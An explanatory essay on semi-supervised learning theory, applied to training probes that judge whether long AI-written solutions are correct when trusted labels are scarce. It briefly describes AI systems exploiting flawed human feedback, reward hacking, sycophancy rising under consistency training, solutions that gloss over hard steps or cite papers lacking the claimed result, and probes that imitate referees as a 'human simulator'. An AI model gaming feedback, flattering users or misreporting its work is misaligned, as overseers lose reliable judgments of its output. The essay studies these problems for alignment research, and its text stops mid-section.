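# When unlabeled data helps supervise superhuman tasks: what semi-supervised learning theory requires

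## The problem of labels nobody can supply

Semi-supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a predictor on both labeled examples, in which someone has attached the right answer to each input, and unlabeled examples, which consist of inputs alone. Photographs, sentences and medical scans accumulate on their own, while every label takes a person's time, sometimes an expert's. Since at least 2000, theorists have studied when unlabeled data improves the predictor, which it does not always do. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) surveys their results and warns at the outset that unlabeled data can also make a predictor worse.

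Developers normally steer a language model with labels from people, who write sample answers or rate the model's own. On tasks beyond human ability, no one can produce these labels reliably at any price. Unlabeled data remains plentiful: questions, the model's answers to them, and the numbers inside the model as it processes both. Semi-supervised learning theory can explain what this data contributes and under what conditions.

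### Judging a long solution

Judging whether a long technical solution is correct requires reading it closely enough to catch a wrong sign. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. One manuscript runs to 199 pages. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), count another fourteen that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

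First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, gives an idea of how much expert work careful labels require. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited thirty specialists to grade 39 AI solutions from the June 2026 round, so that at least two could report on each solution. The problems had known human proofs of eight pages or less. The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered routine steps meticulously but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that do not contain the claimed result. The errors therefore tend to occur where checking takes the most expertise. In October, First Proof (2026) again brought thirty reviewers together, for two days, to grade five systems on ten problems, which yields at most fifty labels.

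Wrong solutions are also hard to recognize. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), a mathematician's account of working with an AI system, describes the system's failures as fluent and plausible, so that a subtly mistaken reduction looks exactly like a sound one. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its own attempts is hard to establish without expert review. But according to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), public collections of open problems already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert has volunteered to check.

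Proof checkers solve part of the problem. A program such as Lean can verify a proof line by line once a person or model has written it in a formal language. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, including the 199-page paper, so length alone does not prevent checking. The obstacle is translating the proof into a formal language. When an OpenAI model settled a question about distances between points in the plane, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, as Epoch AI notes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) adds two limits that faster translation would not remove: the formal statement may not match the intended one, and many important tasks are hard to formalize at all. Proposed experiments and engineering plans are also long technical solutions,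 but they usually contain no theorem to check.

Using whatever labels people can manage is also risky. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, point out that models learn to copy mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit flaws in human feedback. A grader trained on the decisions of hurried referees may learn to predict what they accept rather than what is correct.

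### From a solution to an input and a label

A language model processes text as small pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of typically thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation as input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products to get a score for "true" or "false". Training the probe changes only these weights, not the language model.

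Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to feed probes with contrast pairs. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build them. The researcher writes a prompt that presents a solution and asks whether it is correct, then ends one copy with "Yes" and another with "No". The researcher runs the model on both copies and records the activation at the last token of each, $\phi_i^+$ and $\phi_i^-$. One of the two activations belongs to a true statement, but the researcher can build the pair without knowing which.

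Most of the raw difference between the two vectors comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. Canavan and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation $\mu^+$ from every $\phi_i^+$ and the average "No" activation $\mu^-$ from every $\phi_i^-$. What remains can serve as the input for solution $i$:

$$x_i = (\phi_i^+ - \mu^+) - (\phi_i^- - \mu^-).$$

The label $y_i$ is $+1$ if the solution is actually correct and $-1$ if it is not, regardless of a referee's opinion. A linear probe with weights $w$ scores the solution by $w \cdot x_i$. A method without labels can find a direction $w$ along which the pairs separate, but it cannot determine which end of that direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues choose the orientation that scores better against the real labels, which is in effect one bit of supervision.

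Once the inputs and labels are defined, the textbook framework that Mey and Loog use applies. The learner receives $n$ labeled pairs and $m$ unlabeled inputs from an unknown joint distribution $p(x,y)$, usually with $m$ far larger than $n$, and picks a classifier $h$. The goal is low risk. For yes-or-no labels, risk is the probability that $h(x)$ differs from $y$ on a new example.

### What unlabeled inputs carry information about

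Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

The marginal distribution $p(x)$ describes which input activations are common, which are rare, and whether they cluster, regardless of their labels. The labeling rule $p(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each label at a given input, and is what the learner is trying to estimate. Unlabeled examples are draws from $p(x)$, so any number of them carry information about $p(y \mid x)$ only if the two distributions are related.

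Suppose two people collect the same activations for ten thousand manuscripts. One wants a classifier that separates correct manuscripts from incorrect ones, and the other wants one that separates manuscripts referees would accept from those they would reject. A method that uses only the activations receives identical data both times, so it returns the same classifier. Unless referees would accept exactly the correct manuscripts, the classifier will be wrong for at least one of them, even with another million activation vectors.

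Mey and Loog recount a Bayesian version of the argument that Seeger gave in 2000. Let $\mu$ stand for the parameters of the marginal distribution and $\theta$ for those of the labeling rule, and suppose that prior beliefs about the two are independent. After $n$ labeled and $m$ unlabeled examples, belief about both is proportional to

$$p(\theta)\,p(\mu)\prod_{i=1}^{n+m} p(x_i \mid \mu)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

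The parameter $\theta$ occurs only in its own prior and in the last product, which runs over labeled examples. The unlabeled inputs contribute only terms in $\mu$, so they don't change the belief about $\theta$. Hansen stated in 2009 that unlabeled data matters when some parameter appears in both factors. Suppose correct solutions form one bell-shaped cloud of activations and incorrect ones form another. The centers and widths of the clouds then determine both where inputs fall and which label is likely at each point, so we can learn a good deal about the boundary between the clouds from unlabeled data alone.

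Most assumptions in the literature link the distribution of inputs to their labels in roughly this way. Mey and Loog find that the common ones are all versions of the idea that nearby inputs share a label, where the unlabeled data helps define "nearby".

Unlabeled data can help slightly even when $p(x)$ has no tie to the labeling rule. Risk is an average over $p(x)$, so a linear probe that cannot follow the labeling rule everywhere has lower risk if its errors fall on rare inputs, and unlabeled data helps identify those inputs. Mey and Loog cover methods that gain in this way without assuming any tie, but the guarantees are correspondingly weak.

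### Four situations

People who want a classifier for hard solutions may find themselves with quite different help at hand.

| Situation | Labels available | For long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | None | A stack of manuscripts and a model that can read them |
| A few trusted labels | Correct ones, on a small sample of the hard solutions | The verdicts of an expert panel |
| Many weak labels | Plentiful ones from a fallible source | Quick verdicts from non-experts or a weaker model |
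| Easy questions only | Correct ones, on simpler questions | Textbook exercises with known answers |

Semi-supervised theory was developed for the case of a few trusted labels, where labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same $p(x,y)$. Label-free elicitation tries to get a model's best judgment of what is true without any external labels. Internal Coherence Maximization, the method of Wen and colleagues, is one example. Weak labels cover the right inputs but follow a different rule from $p(y \mid x)$, because their source makes mistakes. The best-known case is weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels data for a stronger one. Labels on easy questions are correct, but their inputs come from another region of $p(x)$, so a boundary that works there is not guaranteed to be right for harder questions. A talk entitled *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes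 this last case as business as usual, with developers training where they have verifiers, using the model where they have none, and hoping that the training carries over.

Unlabeled questions can help a lot in practice. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, compares methods that use different amounts of labeled data. On benchmarks similar to the training data, the best method with a tenth of the labels averaged 47.9% accuracy, against 46.7% with all the labels and 42.7% for the best method with none. On those questions, $p(x)$ must have been related to $p(y \mid x)$, but the same relationship may not hold on questions that nobody can answer.

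### Learning a concept or locating one

For language models, the proposed tie is usually pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Wen and colleagues argue that pretrained models already have rich representations of notions such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness, so later training only has to elicit them. If they are right, the choice of input matters a great deal, because the activations of a model that has read a set of proofs may show a pattern that separates correct proofs from incorrect ones even when the raw text does not.

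Locating a concept is much easier than learning one. Suppose the unlabeled activations single out sixteen prominent directions, and correctness is one of them. Four trusted labels could identify it if each label ruled out half of the remaining candidates. Learning a boundary from scratch in a space of thousands of dimensions would take far more labels. But this shortcut works only if the model already represents the concept. Wen and colleagues tested a label-free method on pairs of poems, where they had privately defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of poetic quality had nothing to do with the sun. Similarly, if a model cannot follow a proof, no direction in its activations will mark the proof as correct.

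The more worrying case is when a concept is present but another concept closely resembles it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the distinction Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers on solutions that referees judge correctly, but they differ on solutions that fool referees, where the referees' labels favor the simulator.

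### Why theory, and in what units

Experiments alone can't easily show which concept a method has found. Researchers need true labels to score a method, so they test it on tasks where people have them. Canavan and colleagues do this with a held-out test set, and acknowledge that no such set would exist for real tasks beyond human ability. Extending the results to those tasks requires an assumption about $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$, and researchers can at least use theory to work out exactly what that assumption must be.

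The UK AI Security Institute has asked for this kind of work through the Alignment Project, a research fund it helps to finance, which began in 2025 and awarded over £27 million in its first round. The fund's agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, calls for empirical and theoretical study of consistency training, which trains a model without human labels to give answers that agree with one another. It gives the example of advice on experimental design, where feedback arrives only after someone has run the experiment. The agenda also warns that some such methods could make a model less aligned, and the Institute has since published evidence that they can. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tried seven methods on 108 deliberately misaligned models. The training generally reduced reward hacking (gaming a training score) but increased sycophancy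 (telling users what they want to hear).

Theorists mostly measure the value of unlabeled data by how much it lowers a problem's sample complexity. The sample complexity is the number of labeled examples a learner needs to come within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the best available classifier's error, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With both set to 0.05, it is the number of graded solutions needed to make it 95% likely that the probe's error rate is within five percentage points of the best probe's. If that number is 500, grading them would take ten meetings the size of First Proof's in October.

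For a given class of problems, the minimax rate is how fast error shrinks with more data for the best method, when each method is judged on the problem that suits it worst. Without special assumptions, the gap to the best classifier typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels. Under the strongest assumptions in Mey and Loog's survey, the gap shrinks exponentially, so a fixed number of extra labels halves it each time. These rates describe worst cases. A method can do better on easier problems, but without labels to check against, it is hard to know whether a given problem is one of these.

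## Why unlabeled data guarantees little without an assumption

Suppose only four inputs ever occur, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The learner knows these probabilities exactly, which is the most it could learn from unlabeled data, and an expert has labeled $a$ and $b$. If any combination of labels is possible, four labelings of $c$ and $d$ remain, and all of them fit what the learner has seen. Whatever the learner predicts for $c$ and $d$, its error is 0 under one of these labelings, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under the others. The average is 0.15, the same as the expected error from guessing both labels by coin toss.

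Knowing $p(x)$ lets the learner work out that its error is at most 0.3, and that it would be more useful for the expert to label $c$ next than $d$. But the learner has no evidence about what the expert's label will be.

In *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) proved a general version for every $p(x)$ on a finite set of inputs. Let $B$ be any learner, including one designed around the exact $p(x)$, and let $A$ be any learner that reproduces the labels it has seen and guesses the rest. Let $Z$ be the total probability of the inputs that have no label. Now take any labeling of the whole set and reverse it on those inputs only. $B$ receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same classifier. The two labelings disagree on every input without a label, so $B$'s errors under them add up to at least $Z$. If $Z$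 is at least $2\epsilon$, then $B$ has an error of at least $\epsilon$ under one of the two. $A$'s error never exceeds $Z$. It follows that, when each learner faces its worst labeling,

$$\Pr[\text{error of } B \ge \epsilon] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[Z \ge 2\epsilon] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[\text{error of } A \ge 2\epsilon].$$

So if $B$ gets within $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ from $n$ labels, $A$ gets within $2\epsilon$ with confidence $1-2\delta$ from the same number of labels, without knowing anything about $p(x)$.

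A linear probe can't produce every labeling, however, so the labels of some inputs limit what it can predict for others. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of classifiers it considers. When this class is restricted, $p(x)$ may help even if it has no link to the labels.

### A learner that knows the distribution exactly

*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) studies an idealized learner that receives some labeled examples and the exact input distribution $p(x)$. A real learner has only a finite sample of unlabeled inputs, so any limit on the idealized learner also applies to a real one.

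They began with thresholds on a line. Suppose $x$ is a single number, such as a score for how suspicious a solution looks, and a solution is correct exactly when its score is at most some unknown $t$. A supervised learner, which has labeled examples only, can place its threshold at the highest score among the solutions labeled correct. Its error reaches $\epsilon$ only if no labeled example falls in the stretch of probability $\epsilon$ just below $t$. With $n$ labels, the chance of that is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, so

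$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

labels are enough. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, that makes 60.

A learner that knows $p(x)$ can do better by placing the threshold between the highest score labeled correct and the lowest score labeled incorrect, with half of the probability in that gap on each side. This takes at most $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\epsilon) + \ln 2/(2\epsilon)$ labels, or 37 in the same example. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that, for small $\epsilon$, no learner can succeed with many fewer than $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\epsilon)$ labels. Knowing $p(x)$ exactly therefore saves at most about half of the labels.

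This result holds for every smooth $p(x)$, meaning one with a density, even if it has two dense clusters with a sparse stretch between them. This is because we can replace each score with the fraction of solutions that score lower. The new scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever $p(x)$ was, and any threshold on the old scale is also a threshold on the new one. So as long as $t$ could be anywhere, all smooth distributions are equally hard. Clusters can help only if we have some reason to expect $t$ to fall between them.

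The result is similar when labels are noisy or no threshold fits perfectly. Even a learner that knows $p(x)$ then needs on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ labels, and a standard method that ignores unlabeled data needs only the same order. Mey and Loog describe a related 2007 result by Lafferty and Wasserman for predicting numbers instead of classes. If the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, a learner that knows the surface has no better worst-case rate than a supervised learner that adapts to it without knowing it in advance. Activations may well lie near such a surface, but that alone wouldn't make unlabeled activations valuable.

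Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that something like this holds for every hypothesis class. Write $n_A(h, p, \epsilon, \delta)$ for the number of labels that a learner $A$ needs when the true classifier is $h$ and the inputs follow $p(x)$. According to the conjecture, every class $H$ has a constant $c$ and a supervised learner $A$ such that, for every $p(x)$ and every learner $B$ that knows it,

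$$\sup_{h \in H} n_A(h,p,\epsilon,\delta) \;\le\; c \cdot \sup_{h \in H} n_B(h,p,\epsilon,\delta)$$

whenever $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small enough. The order of these conditions matters. The constant may depend on the class but not on $p(x)$. $A$ has to be one method that works for all distributions, while $B$ can be a different method for each. The labeling is the worst one in the class for both. A second conjecture makes the same claim for noisy labels.

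### Where the conjecture holds and where it fails

Five years later, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi confirmed much of the noise-free conjecture for some classes and refuted it for others in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*. Their results depend on a class's VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. This dimension is 1 for thresholds and equals the number of weights for a linear probe without a constant term.

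For every class with finite $d$ that contains the two constant classifiers, Darnstädt and colleagues found a supervised learner that, for every $p(x)$, needs at most on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ times as many labels as the best learner designed for that $p(x)$. The supervised learner only has to reach an error of $2\epsilon$, while the learner designed for $p(x)$ has to reach $\epsilon$. They note that no such bound is possible without this allowance, even for some simple classes.

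For classes of infinite VC dimension, the gap can be unlimited. One example uses strings of zeros and ones of any length, drawn from a chosen family of distributions. The label copies one bit, and the learner has to find out which. If the learner also sees unlabeled strings, the number of labels it needs has a bound that doesn't depend on the strings' length. Without unlabeled strings, no fixed number of labels guarantees an error even slightly below one half. A supervised learner can still learn the task for any single length, but it needs more labels as the length grows, so no single constant $c$ works for all finite classes either.

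Golovnev and colleagues show the source of the advantage with a simpler distribution. Each string has $k$ bits. One is a fair coin, and each of the others is 1 with a small probability $\epsilon$, say 0.01. A learner that knows $p(x)$ knows which bit is fair. It only has to decide whether the label copies that bit or copies one of the rare bits, in which case the label is almost always 0. The number of labels this takes doesn't depend on $k$. A supervised learner can't tell from a few strings which bit is fair, because among so many rare bits, some will match all the labels by chance. It needs on the order of $\log k$ labels. The VC dimension of this class is $\log_2 k$, rounded down, so the gap is about as large as the earlier upper bound allows.

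The task resembles finding the direction for correctness among many features of a model's activations. Unlabeled data shows which features vary enough to matter, but not which one corresponds to correctness.

The saving is modest in absolute terms, though. Suppose the label copies the fair bit and $k$ is a billion. Each string labeled 1 eliminates about 99% of the remaining rare bits, so five such strings usually eliminate all of them. The supervised learner needs about ten labels to see five such strings.

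Linear classifiers include these bit-copying rules as special cases. Golovnev and colleagues leave the gap for the full class of linear classifiers as an open problem and could say only that it lies between a constant and the order of the dimension. For a probe on thousands of numbers, the gap could therefore be anywhere from negligible to very large.

### The worst distribution for everyone

In *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016) proved a limit that looks, at first, as if it rules out such gaps. It holds for every class with finite $d \ge 2$ when some classifier in the class is perfect. For any learner, however many unlabeled inputs it has, there is a distribution on which its expected error after $n$ labels is at least

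$$\frac{d-1}{2en}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

provided that $n$ is at least $d-1$. The learner's best possible worst-case error is thus of order $d/n$. A supervised method that Hanneke published in 2015 already achieves this order without looking at any unlabeled data.

The proof uses the same idea as the example of four inputs at the start of this section. It puts all the probability on $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, so the labels of some reveal nothing about the others. For a probe with 4,096 weights, the formula implies that a learner facing the worst distribution needs about 15,000 labels to bring its expected error down to 5%, which would take First Proof's reviewers three hundred meetings.

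The bound is consistent with the gap for bit-copying rules because the two results compare different things. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz evaluate each learner on the distribution that is hardest for it, where access to $p(x)$ doesn't help. Golovnev and colleagues compare two learners on the same distribution, which is easy for a learner given $p(x)$ and hard for one without it. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz note that their bound doesn't settle the 2008 conjecture, which concerns each $p(x)$ separately.

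| Result | Hypothesis class | Distribution of inputs | Value of knowing $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovnev and colleagues | All labelings of a finite set | Every $p(x)$ | At most a factor of 2 in $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ |
| Ben-David and colleagues | Thresholds on a line | Every smooth $p(x)$ | Saves about half of the labels |
| Darnstädt and colleagues | Any class with finite $d$ and both constant classifiers | Every $p(x)$ | At most a factor of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, if the supervised learner may have twice the error |
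| Golovnev and colleagues | Rules that copy one of $k$ bits | Some $p(x)$ for each supervised learner | A factor of order $\log k$ |
| Darnstädt and colleagues | One class with infinite $d$ | A special family | Unlimited |
| Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz | Any class with finite $d \ge 2$ | The worst $p(x)$ for each learner | No change to the order $d/n$ |

### When the learning rate improves

A factor of two, or even of $d$, leaves the learning rate unchanged, because error still shrinks at the same pace as labels accumulate. In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) count unlabeled data as improving the rate only if the worst-case excess error with it, divided by the worst-case excess error without it, goes to zero as the number of labels grows. Both worst cases are taken over the same fixed set of problems. The number of unlabeled inputs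 can be large, but it must be a fixed function of the number of labels, such as $n^2$.

Many earlier demonstrations don't meet this standard. Some give the semi-supervised learner the exact $p(x)$. Others change the set of problems as the samples grow, so that the problems stay just easy enough for the learner with unlabeled data and just too hard for the learner without it. Others assume that the relevant features of $p(x)$ are easy to estimate, for example because clusters always have a wide gap between them. Göpfert and colleagues accept this last kind of improvement as real but consider it restrictive.

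They show why assuming exact knowledge of $p(x)$ can be misleading. Suppose a learner succeeds with $n$ labeled and $u$ unlabeled inputs. A supervised learner with $n+u$ labeled inputs could ignore $u$ of the labels and succeed too. So if a problem is impossible to learn from any number of labeled inputs, a finite supply of unlabeled data can't make it learnable. The unlimited gap that Darnstädt and colleagues found is consistent with this, because the number of unlabeled strings their learner needs grows with the length of the strings, and no fixed number is enough for all lengths.

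By the same argument, a learner with $n$ labeled inputs and $10n$ unlabeled ones can do no better than the best supervised learner with $11n$ labels. If error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the unlabeled data can reduce it by a factor of at most $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$. The rate can improve only if the ratio of unlabeled to labeled inputs grows without limit.

Even unlimited unlabeled data won't change the rate if the labels are free to vary in some region of the input space. Suppose the labels there are almost coin flips, leaning slightly toward "correct" in one possible world and slightly toward "incorrect" in another, while $p(x)$ is the same in both. Only labels can distinguish the two worlds. Göpfert and colleagues prove that if a set of problems contains such pairs with arbitrarily small leanings, the rate stays at $1/\sqrt{n}$ even for a learner that knows $p(x)$. The theorem covers classes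 of finite VC dimension and requires the region to meet a mild technical condition, but the region can be small.

Linking $p(x)$ to the labels removes this obstacle, but it may not be enough. One of their examples has only two inputs, and the more common one is more likely to be correct. A learner that knows $p(x)$ needs no labels, but one that has only samples must work out which input is more common. If the split is 50.1% to 49.9%, it takes roughly 700,000 unlabeled inputs to be 95% sure, and for any larger sample there is a split too close to detect with that confidence. Choosing the wrong input can cause a large loss however close the split is, so the worst-case rate is still $1/\sqrt{n}$.

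The rate improves under a stronger link. Suppose an input's chance of being correct equals its share of $p(x)$. When the split is nearly even, both inputs are correct about half the time, so choosing the wrong one adds little error. With $u$ unlabeled inputs, the excess error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n+u}$, so $n^2$ unlabeled inputs give a rate of $1/n$. Göpfert and colleagues call their examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

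### Certifying a guarantee

A proof that a method designed for a particular $p(x)$ needs very few labels there is of little use unless the inputs really follow that distribution. Darnstädt and Simon asked in 2011 whether a supervised learner could nearly match such methods on every $p(x)$ at once, an ability they called smart learning. They showed that this is possible for most distributions, with the sense of "most" fixed in advance, but doing it for all of them turned out to be impossible. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) traces the failure to distributions that look alike in a sample but call for different methods.

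One proposal is to credit a custom-made method only with the accuracy that unlabeled data can confirm. A certifier is a function that takes an unlabeled sample and returns an estimate of the method's error. It is sound if, for every distribution under consideration, including those the method wasn't designed for, its average output is at least as large as the method's expected error under the worst labeling in the class. A certifier that always returns 1 is sound but useless, so a good one must also return a small number when the inputs follow the intended distribution.

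The main example has $N$ possible inputs, and every labeling in the class gives the same label to all but $\sqrt{N}$ of them. When $N = 10{,}000$, for example, 9,900 inputs share one label and 100 are exceptions. For every input, the method predicts the most common label among its labeled examples.

If all inputs are equally likely, one label is nearly enough. With probability 0.99, the labeled example is an ordinary one, and the method errs only on the 1% of exceptions. With probability 0.01, it is an exception, and the method errs on the other 99%. The expected error is

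$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.02,$$

or about $2/\sqrt{N}$.

Now suppose that only 1,000 of the inputs ever occur, all equally often, including all 100 exceptions. The exceptions then make up 10% of the inputs the learner sees, and the expected error after one label rises to 18%. To rule this out, a certifier can check the unlabeled sample for repeated inputs. A sample of 20 provides little evidence, because it has no repeats 98% of the time if all 10,000 inputs occur and 83% of the time if only 1,000 do. A sample of 100 has no repeats 61% of the time if all 10,000 occur, but less than 1% of the time if only 1,000 do.

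A certifier also has to guard against many other uneven distributions. According to Dughmi and Pour, it needs on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ samples, which is 100 here. The method reaches an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ with a single label, but confirming this takes at least about $\sqrt{N}$ inputs.

A hundred unlabeled inputs are easy to collect, so certification is no obstacle in this example. But activations consist of thousands of numbers and almost never repeat exactly, so we would learn nothing by counting repeats. A certifier for a probe would have to test some coarser property of $p(x)$, and the guarantee would have to depend on that property alone.

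Changing the standard allowed Dughmi and Pour to prove that supervised learning meets it, though with more labels and a higher error bound. They use the one-inclusion graph learner, which predicts each example's label from the other labeled examples so as to minimize the worst-case number of mistakes. Suppose a custom-made method has a certified error of $\alpha$ with $n$ labels. For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the one-inclusion graph learner has an error of at most $e\alpha + \eta$ with about $en^2/\eta$ labels, for every hypothesis class and every $p(x)$. With $n = 50$ and $\eta = 0.05$, that is about 136,000 labels.

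The constants may be loose, but the square is necessary, because Dughmi and Pour built a class for which no supervised learner can succeed with substantially fewer than $n^2$ labels. Knowing $p(x)$ can therefore help a great deal even if we count only what we can certify from unlabeled data. This class has infinite VC dimension, so it doesn't conflict with the limit that Darnstädt and colleagues proved for finite $d$. If we consider only a restricted family of distributions, certification can become easier, and for some families no supervised learner can do as well, however many labels it gets.

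### What unlabeled data cannot check

A certifier confirms a property of $p(x)$, but its result depends on the unchecked assumption that the true labeling belongs to the hypothesis class. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the assumption is that all but 100 share a label. If 5,000 are actually correct and 5,000 incorrect, the unlabeled sample looks the same, and the certifier still outputs an error of a few percent for a method that is wrong half the time.

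Unlabeled data alone also cannot establish a link between $p(x)$ and the truth. With enough activations from long solutions, a researcher could show that the activations form two well-separated clusters, or that a new batch resembles an old one. But the clusters might correspond to algebra and geometry rather than to correct and incorrect solutions.

In 2008, Ben-David and colleagues identified a serious gap in the field: there was no reliable way to check whether the usual assumptions hold for a given problem. They also proved that a wrong assumption can do permanent harm. Suppose a learner uses $p(x)$ to narrow its class to the compatible hypotheses, those that satisfy the assumed link between $p(x)$ and the labels. If the true classifier differs from each of them on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, the learner's error stays above $\epsilon$ no matter how many labels it collects.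 A supervised learner that kept the whole class would eventually get its error below $\epsilon$.

Mey and Loog report that Krijthe and Loog studied a broad group of classifiers in 2018, looking for semi-supervised versions that never do worse than the supervised ones. They found that, under mild conditions, there is always some labeling of the unlabeled inputs for which the semi-supervised version does worse on those inputs than the supervised one.

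A few labels are enough to check the link. Suppose a researcher has built a classifier from unlabeled data and an assumed link, and wants to know whether its error is below 5%. If the error were 5% or more, the chance of 59 correct predictions in a row on randomly chosen solutions would be at most $0.95^{59}$, which is less than 5%. Passing this test is therefore some reason to trust the classifier, and it takes only 59 labels, whereas a probe might need 15,000 in the worst case to learn from labels alone. But the labels must be correct, and they must be for the hard solutions themselves, not easier ones. If nobody can supply 59 such labels, the link remains an assumption.

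## Clusters and low-density boundaries

The most widely used links between $p(x)$ and the labels are geometric. They relate how labels vary across the input space to where inputs are concentrated or sparse. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a solution with activation $x$ is correct. The best possible classifier predicts "correct" wherever $q(x)$ exceeds one half, so its boundary is where $q(x)$ crosses one half. A region is dense if $p(x)$ is at least a chosen level $\lambda$ throughout it.

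*Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, the opening chapter of Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien's 2006 textbook, gives four assumptions in words. More formally, they look roughly like this:

| Assumption | Statement |
|---|---|
| Smoothness | If $x$ and $x'$ are close and lie in a dense region, $q(x)$ and $q(x')$ are close |
| Cluster | On each connected part of the dense region, $q(x)$ stays on one side of one half |
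| Low-density separation | $p(x) < \lambda$ everywhere along the boundary |
| Manifold | Inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it |

Supervised learning already assumes a form of smoothness, because generalizing from examples would be impossible if nearby inputs had unrelated labels. The semi-supervised assumption is weaker because it allows labels to change abruptly where inputs are sparse.

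For a given $\lambda$, the cluster assumption and low-density separation are equivalent, because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. But they suggest different algorithms. The cluster assumption suggests finding clusters and then labeling each one, while low-density separation suggests pushing the boundary away from the unlabeled inputs, which doesn't require identifying clusters.

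Smoothness is weaker than the cluster assumption. For example, $q(x)$ could fall evenly from 0.9 to 0.1 along a dense row of a thousand activations. The value of $q(x)$ would differ by less than 0.001 between neighbors, yet the two ends of the row would have opposite labels.

The manifold assumption has caused confusion because, as Mey and Loog point out, it has two definitions. The definition in the table doesn't mention labels. The other, from Belkin and colleagues in 2006, adds that inputs close to each other along the surface have similar label probabilities. On a rolled-up sheet of paper, two points on neighboring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, so this definition allows them to have different labels. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) treats this second definition as the cluster assumption for clusters that are low-dimensional surfaces.

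### Pictures in which they come apart

A single round cloud of activations can have mostly correct solutions on the left, mostly incorrect ones on the right, and a gradual change in between. Smoothness then holds, but the cluster assumption fails because one dense region contains both labels. This can happen even if each label has its own peak. When two equally common bell curves have the same width and their peaks are less than two standard deviations apart, their sum has only one peak, halfway between them, so the best boundary runs through the densest point. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2008 that common semi-supervised methods can predict poorly even when each label has its own single-peaked distribution.

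Correct solutions might form seven separate clouds and incorrect ones three. The cluster assumption holds in this case, but many of the gaps between clouds don't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. Unlabeled data doesn't show which clouds share a label, so each cloud needs its own. With a hundred equally common clouds, a researcher needs to label about 300 randomly chosen solutions before the clouds without a label contain, on average, less than 5% of all solutions.

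The last picture again shows solutions that form one cluster for algebra and another for geometry. If half of the solutions in each cluster are correct, the boundary between correct and incorrect solutions crosses both clusters. The gap between the clusters is an excellent low-density boundary, but it separates solutions by topic rather than by correctness.

### Voting inside clusters

Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, formalized the cluster assumption and proved a theorem from it. The clusters are the connected parts $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ of the dense region $\{x : p(x) \ge \lambda\}$. The learner estimates this region from the unlabeled inputs, splits it into connected parts, merges any that nearly touch, and gives each part the majority label among the labeled examples in it.

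How well this works depends on how common each cluster is and how one-sided its labels are. Rigollet combines the two in

$$\delta_j = \int_{T_j} |2q(x)-1|\,p(x)\,dx.$$

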